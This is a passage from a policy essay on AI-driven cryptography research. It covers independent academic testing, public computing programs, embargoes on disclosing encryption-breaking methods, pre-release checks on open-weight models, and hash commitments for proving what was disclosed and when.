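The draft Great American AI Act would help a narrower group, the maintainers of critical open-source software. Developers would have to give them access to advanced models that can find and repair flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would also create AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and organize a public hackathon to test models. The testbeds and hackathon would be useful, but neither would give a professor the right to test a model that its developer wants to keep from critics.

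Researchers also need to know what didn't work. If a company spends months trying to break an encryption standard and fails, that is evidence that the standard is strong. Chris Peikert, a member of the cryptographers' panel, has urged AI companies to publish unsuccessful attempts and to give academics their strongest models and enough computing time to use them. The panel also asked for the results of such attempts, including how much effort went into each one, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic partly did this when it reported that its lattice research had found no better attack using ordinary computers.

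### Can public computers make researchers less dependent?

Academics who can't afford computing power often get it from the companies they study, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Public computing could reduce this dependence. The main American program is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models.

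The pilot is small by AI industry standards. In 2025 the foundation said it had supported more than 400 research teams, and it offered up to $35 million over five years for a center to run a permanent program. That is at most $7 million a year, about 5% of the computing cost of one run at the FRONTIER Act's lowest threshold. The center's budget is mostly for coordination, and other agencies and companies provide the computers. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year.

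The companies' contributions also weaken the program's independence. Nvidia promised the pilot $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The gifts pay for useful research, but a program meant to free academics from the industry shouldn't depend on its donations. Congress could replace both contributions for $50 million, less than half of what the two AI campaign networks spent on the 2026 midterms.

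Britain has built more of its own capacity. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which fully opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. On the assumptions above, the whole machine would take about a year and a half to complete one run of 10²⁶ operations.

Academics don't need to match the companies, however. Renting 16 chips for 90 days to test an open-weight model would cost about $69,000. Public computing can therefore support a lot of independent testing for the price of one frontier model, but only if researchers have a good model to test. They can run open-weight models on public machines, while a closed model normally stays with its developer.

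### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Open research is one of the few checks on regulatory capture that doesn't require anyone's permission. If a developer and a friendly agency both call a model safe, an outsider with the weights can prove them wrong. Publication also makes systems stronger. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist on the cryptographers' panel, told NPR that only attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models would make people trust it more.

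Publishing some discoveries does harm that nobody can undo. According to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a company published a practical way to break that encryption, a hospital could upgrade its systems but couldn't protect the records that someone had already copied. Publishing a recipe for a pathogen would be worse, since there may be no vaccine.

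A fair rule would separate the warning from the method. The public should promptly learn that a weakness exists, how serious it is and what to do, and normally which systems are affected. The government's December warning gave most of this information but didn't name the algorithms. That omission may not have hidden much, because Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away from P-256, a common encryption standard, and anyone could guess why.

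The method could stay secret for a fixed period, such as six months, after which anyone who wanted an extension would have to justify it to a panel that included outside cryptographers. Without review, an embargo could last a very long time, because upgrades will finish at different times. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to upgrade their systems by mid-2027, but federal agencies have until 2035, according to MeriTalk.

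Open weights need stricter checks before release, because a review afterwards comes too late. A developer should test the model as a criminal would use it, with the safeguards removed and some extra training on dangerous tasks. It could also sell access to the model for a few months before releasing the weights, so that outsiders can find problems while the developer can still switch the model off. Congress could require the largest developers to get a verifier's report before release. The verifier should compare the model with those people can already download. Otherwise, the law would stop American developers from releasing models no more dangerous than the Chinese ones already available.

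Companies could also prove what they knew without revealing it. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one word produces a completely different code. A developer could add random characters to its secret findings, publish the hash on the day it told the government, and release the document years later. Anyone could then confirm that it was the original and see how long officials had kept it secret. The random characters are needed to stop people from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the hash. In November, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder, posted a hash of the title of one of Anthropic's lattice papers without adding any, and somebody worked out the title by the next morning.
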